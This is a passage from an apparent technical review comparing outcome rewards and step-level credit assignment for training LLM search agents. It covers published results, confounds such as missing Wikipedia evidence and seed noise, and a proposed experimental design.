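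*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents Tree-GRPO, which starts a few rollouts and then branches from their intermediate steps. Comparing branches with the same beginning shows which continuation worked better. An extra branch takes about half as much computation as a full rollout on average, so two rollouts with two extra branches each produce six rollouts with the computation of four. On questions that require several facts, Tree-GRPO raised exact match from 31.8% to 36.8% with a 3-billion-parameter model, but only from 36.4% to 37.8% with a 7-billion-parameter model.

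IGPO rewards each search by how much it raises the model's log-probability of the reference answer. *CIGPO* (2026), which uses a similar reward, reports an average total gain of 4.06 in correct rollouts and 2.10 in wrong ones, but cautions that the correct rollouts may have had easier questions.

Suppose four rollouts try to answer "Which building overtook the Eiffel Tower as the world's tallest structure?"

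| Rollout | Searches | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ticket prices, then rival buildings | Right |
| B | Rival buildings | Right |
| C | Ticket prices | Wrong |
| D | Rival buildings | Wrong |

The next table shows the credit for each step of rollout A, using a discount of 0.9 per step and weighting GiGPO's two advantages equally. The probability of "Chrysler Building" is 0.1 until the agent finds the right page and 0.8 afterwards. GiGPO treats every context that ends with that page as the same state. For Tree-GRPO, A and C branch after their shared search for ticket prices, and B and D branch after their shared search for rival buildings.

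| Method | Search for ticket prices | Search for rival buildings | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| GiGPO | +1.89 | +2.00 | +1.71 |
| IGPO | +0.32 | +1.72 | +1 |
| Tree-GRPO | +2, cancelled by −2 in rollout C | +2 | +2 |

IGPO separates the two searches most clearly because the page of ticket prices did not make the answer more likely. GiGPO gives the search for ticket prices a large positive advantage in rollout A, because that rollout recovered from it, but −2.00 in rollout C. With Tree-GRPO, A and C share that search, so its credit cancels out and the update favours only what A did next.

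### Outcome rewards under equal conditions

Zhao and colleagues trained each method on the same 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with eight rollouts per question and up to four searches per rollout. They tested the agents on 4,125 questions from five collections. "Hermes" is the tool format that matches the instruction-tuned models' earlier training, and "tags" is the simpler format of Search-R1. The table shows average exact match:

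| Model and tool format | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5% | 47.2% | 49.1% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2% | 44.6% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.6% | 41.2% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, tags | 45.5% | 43.5% | 29.7% | 40.5% |

The outcome reward came first in three of the five settings. IGPO did badly with the base model, perhaps because a weaker model's probabilities are a poor guide to whether a search helped.

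These rankings are less certain than they look in the table. Each score averages four sets of answers, which reduces the effect of random variation in answers but not in training, and the researchers report no repeated training runs with different seeds. They also chose a different learning rate for each method to prevent collapse. IGPO's final reward was F1 while the outcome-only agent's was exact match, so the two differ in outcome reward as well as in the credit given to steps.

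### The missing documents

The largest problem Zhao and colleagues found was that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia used in many search-agent studies lacked 295,331 documents that the question collections list as supporting evidence. As a result, 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions had evidence that no search could find.

The outcome-only agent answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once, though agents might be expected to fail them all and so learn nothing from them. For 866 of them, the group contained both right and wrong answers, so on about a tenth of the training set the agent was rewarded for answers that probably came from memory or guessing. The step-credit methods had the same problem, with 698 to 890 such groups.

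Restoring the missing documents during training raised exact match by 5.8 points for outcome-only training, 5.4 for IGPO, 3.1 for GiGPO and 2.1 for Tree-GRPO. All the agents were tested on the repaired collection. The paper claims that restoring the documents matters more than the choice of algorithm. This is true for outcome-only training and IGPO, whose gains exceeded the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst methods, but not for GiGPO and Tree-GRPO.

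The incomplete collection also hid differences between methods. When the researchers both trained and tested on it, all four scored between 35.8% and 36.9%, and outcome-only training came third.

Bad training signals explain only part of the damage from unanswerable questions. The outcome-only agent scored 43.7% on the repaired collection when it trained on those questions, about 46% when the researchers dropped them, and 49.5% when they became answerable. Much of the benefit of making them answerable therefore came from having more usable questions.

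### Settings that change the winner

Changing the batch size, the number of questions per round of training, could reverse the ranking. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tags, increasing it from 32 to 64 raised outcome-only training's score from 39.6% to 44.9% and moved that method from third place to first, while Tree-GRPO fell from first to last. With Qwen3-8B and Hermes, however, outcome-only training led at all five batch sizes.

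That lead did not survive a higher limit on searches. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B with Hermes when the same limit applied in training and testing:

| Maximum searches | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.5% | 47.2% | 49.1% | 44.6% |
| 8 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 45.2% | 44.7% |
| 16 | 37.9% | 45.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% |
| 32 | 43.3% | 42.3% | 44.9% | 44.3% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that simple outcome rewards are competitive or better in most settings. A more cautious conclusion is that these rewards do well when the agent is limited to four searches. Longer rollouts might make step credit more useful, but outcome-only training did worse with 16 searches than with 32, which suggests that chance also affected the results.

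Longer training doesn't necessarily improve the baseline. In separate runs of about 700 updates, performance usually peaked in the first half and then declined. For a fair comparison, researchers should therefore save several versions of each agent during training and choose between them using questions that aren't in the final test.

### Better queries without better answers

Zhao and colleagues also measured searching directly. At each step of a trained agent's rollout, they asked the untrained model to write the next query from the same history. They then compared how many of the annotated supporting documents each query found, and how much its results overlapped with earlier ones:

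| Measure | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per question | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| Recall, trained (untrained) | 37.2% (41.7%) | 49.6% (40.0%) | 43.1% (43.6%) | 39.8% (42.6%) |
| Overlap, trained (untrained) | 4.2% (7.9%) | 10.5% (7.6%) | 40.2% (36.0%) | 26.5% (8.7%) |
| Exact match | 64.0% | 63.5% | 66.1% | 59.5% |

The GiGPO agent's queries found far more of the evidence than the outcome-only agent's, but its answers were no more accurate. GiGPO's discount favours short rollouts, which may be why the agent stopped searching sooner. IGPO rewards every informative search, and its agent searched and repeated itself the most.

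The outcome-only agent's queries had lower recall than the untrained model's, so training did not make each query better at finding evidence. It did make the agent repeat itself less. These results may be connected, because repeating a successful search would score well if recall counts documents the agent has already found.

### What to reward and where to put the reward

A step reward can fail because the method for identifying good steps is wrong or because the credit goes to the wrong place. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested these two causes separately in another paper called *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on 14,000 synthetic questions, each with a list of subquestions and the passages that answer them.

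The comparison used three measures of progress. Coverage is the share of subquestions whose supporting passages the agent has found. Coverage with dependencies counts a subquestion only after the agent has found evidence for the ones it builds on. Answer match is 1 once any retrieved document contains the final answer, much like DeSA's recall reward.

One question is which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. A single search returned the passages identifying the monarch and the father's dynasty, but not the one identifying the father. Coverage is therefore 2/3, but coverage with dependencies is 1/3, because the dynasty doesn't count until the agent has identified the father.

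The researchers used each measure in two ways. The scalar version adds a quarter of the agent's total progress to the F1 of its answer, and ordinary GRPO spreads the result over the whole rollout. The local version leaves the outcome reward alone and changes the advantage of the query that made the progress:

$$A_{\text{query}}=A_{\text{outcome}}+0.5\,\frac{L}{Q}\,\ell$$

Here ℓ is the query's new progress relative to that of searches at the same point in other rollouts for the same question, measured in standard deviations. L is the number of tokens in the whole search call, and Q is the number in the query. If a 30-token call contains a 10-token query and ℓ is 1, the advantage of each query token rises by 1.5. A useful search can therefore have a positive advantage even in a failed rollout.

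| Progress measure | Scalar, average F1 | Local, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | 51.25 | – |
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

All six versions beat outcome-only training on the 3,197 test questions, and local credit beat scalar credit for every measure. Answer match requires only the reference answers that the outcome reward already uses, so its gain of 2.3 points with local credit can't come from extra annotations.

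The best control shuffled the local credit among searches at the same point in different rollouts for the same question. This kept the amounts of credit the same but often gave them to the wrong search. Average F1 fell from 54.34 to 52.22 with coverage credit and from 53.51 to 50.39 with answer-match credit. The benefit therefore depended on rewarding the search that had made the progress, though shuffled coverage credit still did slightly better than no step credit.

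Huang and colleagues also tested whether step credit mainly helps in groups where every answer has the same score. Coverage credit reached 52.07 when they applied it only to those groups and 54.02 when they applied it only to groups with differing scores. Most of the benefit therefore came from groups where the outcome reward was already active. Because the two restrictions removed different amounts of credit, the results don't show exactly how much each type of group contributed.

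The comparison between local and scalar credit has a similar weakness, because the two may change the model by different amounts. The researchers suggest repeating it with updates of equal strength. They also don't report repeating training with different seeds, and their test collections influenced decisions during development. They compared every version with the same outcome-only run, so if that run scored low by chance, all six step rewards would look better than they are.

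On another 1,200 questions, local coverage credit raised the average share of evidence found from 27.5% to 32.0%, with almost the same number of searches. At equal coverage, the two agents' answers had similar F1 scores. The reward seems to have improved how the agent finds evidence more than how it uses it. But the agents reached each level of coverage on different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

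### An earlier claim about data efficiency

*Process vs. Outcome Reward* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger advantage for process rewards. Its agent, ReasonRAG, averaged 34.4% exact match after training on about 5,000 questions, compared with 32.8% for a Search-R1 agent trained on 90,000.

The researchers made the step data with GPT-4o, which explored a tree of possible queries, evidence extracts and answers. The value of a step is meant to be the average F1 of simulated completions, reduced for every extra step. To save time, they instead gave a language model the correct answer and had it score GPT-4o's partial reasoning. They then picked pairs of alternative steps with different values, which gave 13,289 pairs from 4,603 questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the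 better response in each pair.

The Search-R1 agent in the headline comparison was a published model trained with PPO, so it differed from ReasonRAG in both algorithm and amount of training data. ReasonRAG also trained on questions from three of the five test collections, while Search-R1 had trained on only one of those. Zhang and colleagues also added documents from the question collections to their copy of Wikipedia, and Search-R1 hadn't had those documents during training.

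A second experiment came closer to a fair test by using the same model and the same sequence of stages:

| Training | Questions | Average exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.0% |
| Imitating the preferred steps | 5,000 | 23.9% |
| Outcome reward | 5,000 | 21.3% |
| Outcome reward | 10,000 | 32.0% |
| Process preferences (DPO) | 5,000 | 34.5% |

With equal numbers of questions, the agent trained on process preferences scored 13.2 points higher than the outcome-only agent. Imitating GPT-4o's preferred steps helped very little, so access to its text alone doesn't explain the gain. But the outcome-only agent was trained with reinforcement learning instead of DPO and had no information from GPT-4o. It also gained 10.7 points when its data doubled, which suggests that the smaller run had barely begun to learn. The experiment shows that training on process preferences with DPO can work with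 few questions, but not that process rewards were the reason.

ReasonRAG also needed fewer GPU hours to reach a given score. Those hours don't include GPT-4o's work on the step data, which a developer would have to pay for.

### Why the results conflict

The accuracy results differ across the three comparisons. Zhao and colleagues often found no benefit from step credit, Huang and colleagues found gains of 1.4 to 3.1 points, and Zhang and colleagues found a large gain with a different algorithm and a stronger model's help. Better step information could explain some of the difference, since Huang and colleagues' coverage reward uses annotated evidence and Zhao and colleagues' methods don't, but it can't explain why answer match also helped. Huang and colleagues also used a smaller model, different questions and a different way of assigning credit, and no study has varied these one at a time.

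In both 2026 comparisons, though, step credit changed how agents searched, even when accuracy changed little. Accuracy alone would not have revealed GiGPO's better queries. *EG-GRPO* (2026) gives another example. Outcome rewards rose similarly with and without step credit, but evidence coverage rose steadily only with it. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO on outcomes cited fewer pages and met fewer of the listed requirements than it had before reinforcement learning.

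None of the three comparisons measured the quality of the trained agents' reasoning. Zhao and colleagues measured queries, and Huang and colleagues measured the evidence found. Zhang and colleagues showed a few examples of reasoning, but they used the language model's scores to build the training data, not to compare the finished agents. Future comparisons could assess reasoning with the faithfulness checks behind VERITAS.

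### A minimal design

A developer with a fact-checking team could start with four arms:

| Arm | Reward | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | Shows whether training improved or harmed each measure |
| Outcome only | Right verdict | The baseline |
| Outcome and steps | Right verdict, plus credit for each search that finds a key fact | Tests the step reward |
| Outcome and shuffled steps | The same credit, moved among searches for the same claim | Tests whether the credit has to reach the right search |

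The comparison uses three seeds for each of the three trained arms, for a total of nine runs. In the earlier comparison of rewards for small search agents, scores from different seeds had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the same is true here, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/3) ≈ 1.6 points, so only gaps above about 3.3 points (two standard errors) would be distinguishable from seed noise. Detecting a 2-point gap would take about eight seeds per arm.

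Every arm should have the same documents, claims, number of rollouts and limit on searches. The developer should try the same few learning rates and batch sizes for each reward, then use a separate set of claims to choose each agent's final version. If a model judges the steps, the developer should report its cost with the cost of training. It is also worth testing the outcome-only arm with extra rollouts that cost as much as the judge, because a developer could spend the money on those instead.

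The test should report accuracy for each verdict label and include some claims about recent events. The developer should also confirm that the documents contain the evidence to settle the claims.

The comparison should measure steps differently from the way the step reward scores them. If the reward counts key facts found, the test could measure whether thoughts follow from the evidence and whether blanking a report changes the verdict. People who don't know which arm produced a rollout should also judge the reasoning behind a sample of correct verdicts. With 100 verdicts per arm and about 70% of them soundly reasoned, a gap of 13 percentage points between arms equals two standard errors. With 400 per arm, two standard errors is 6.5 points.
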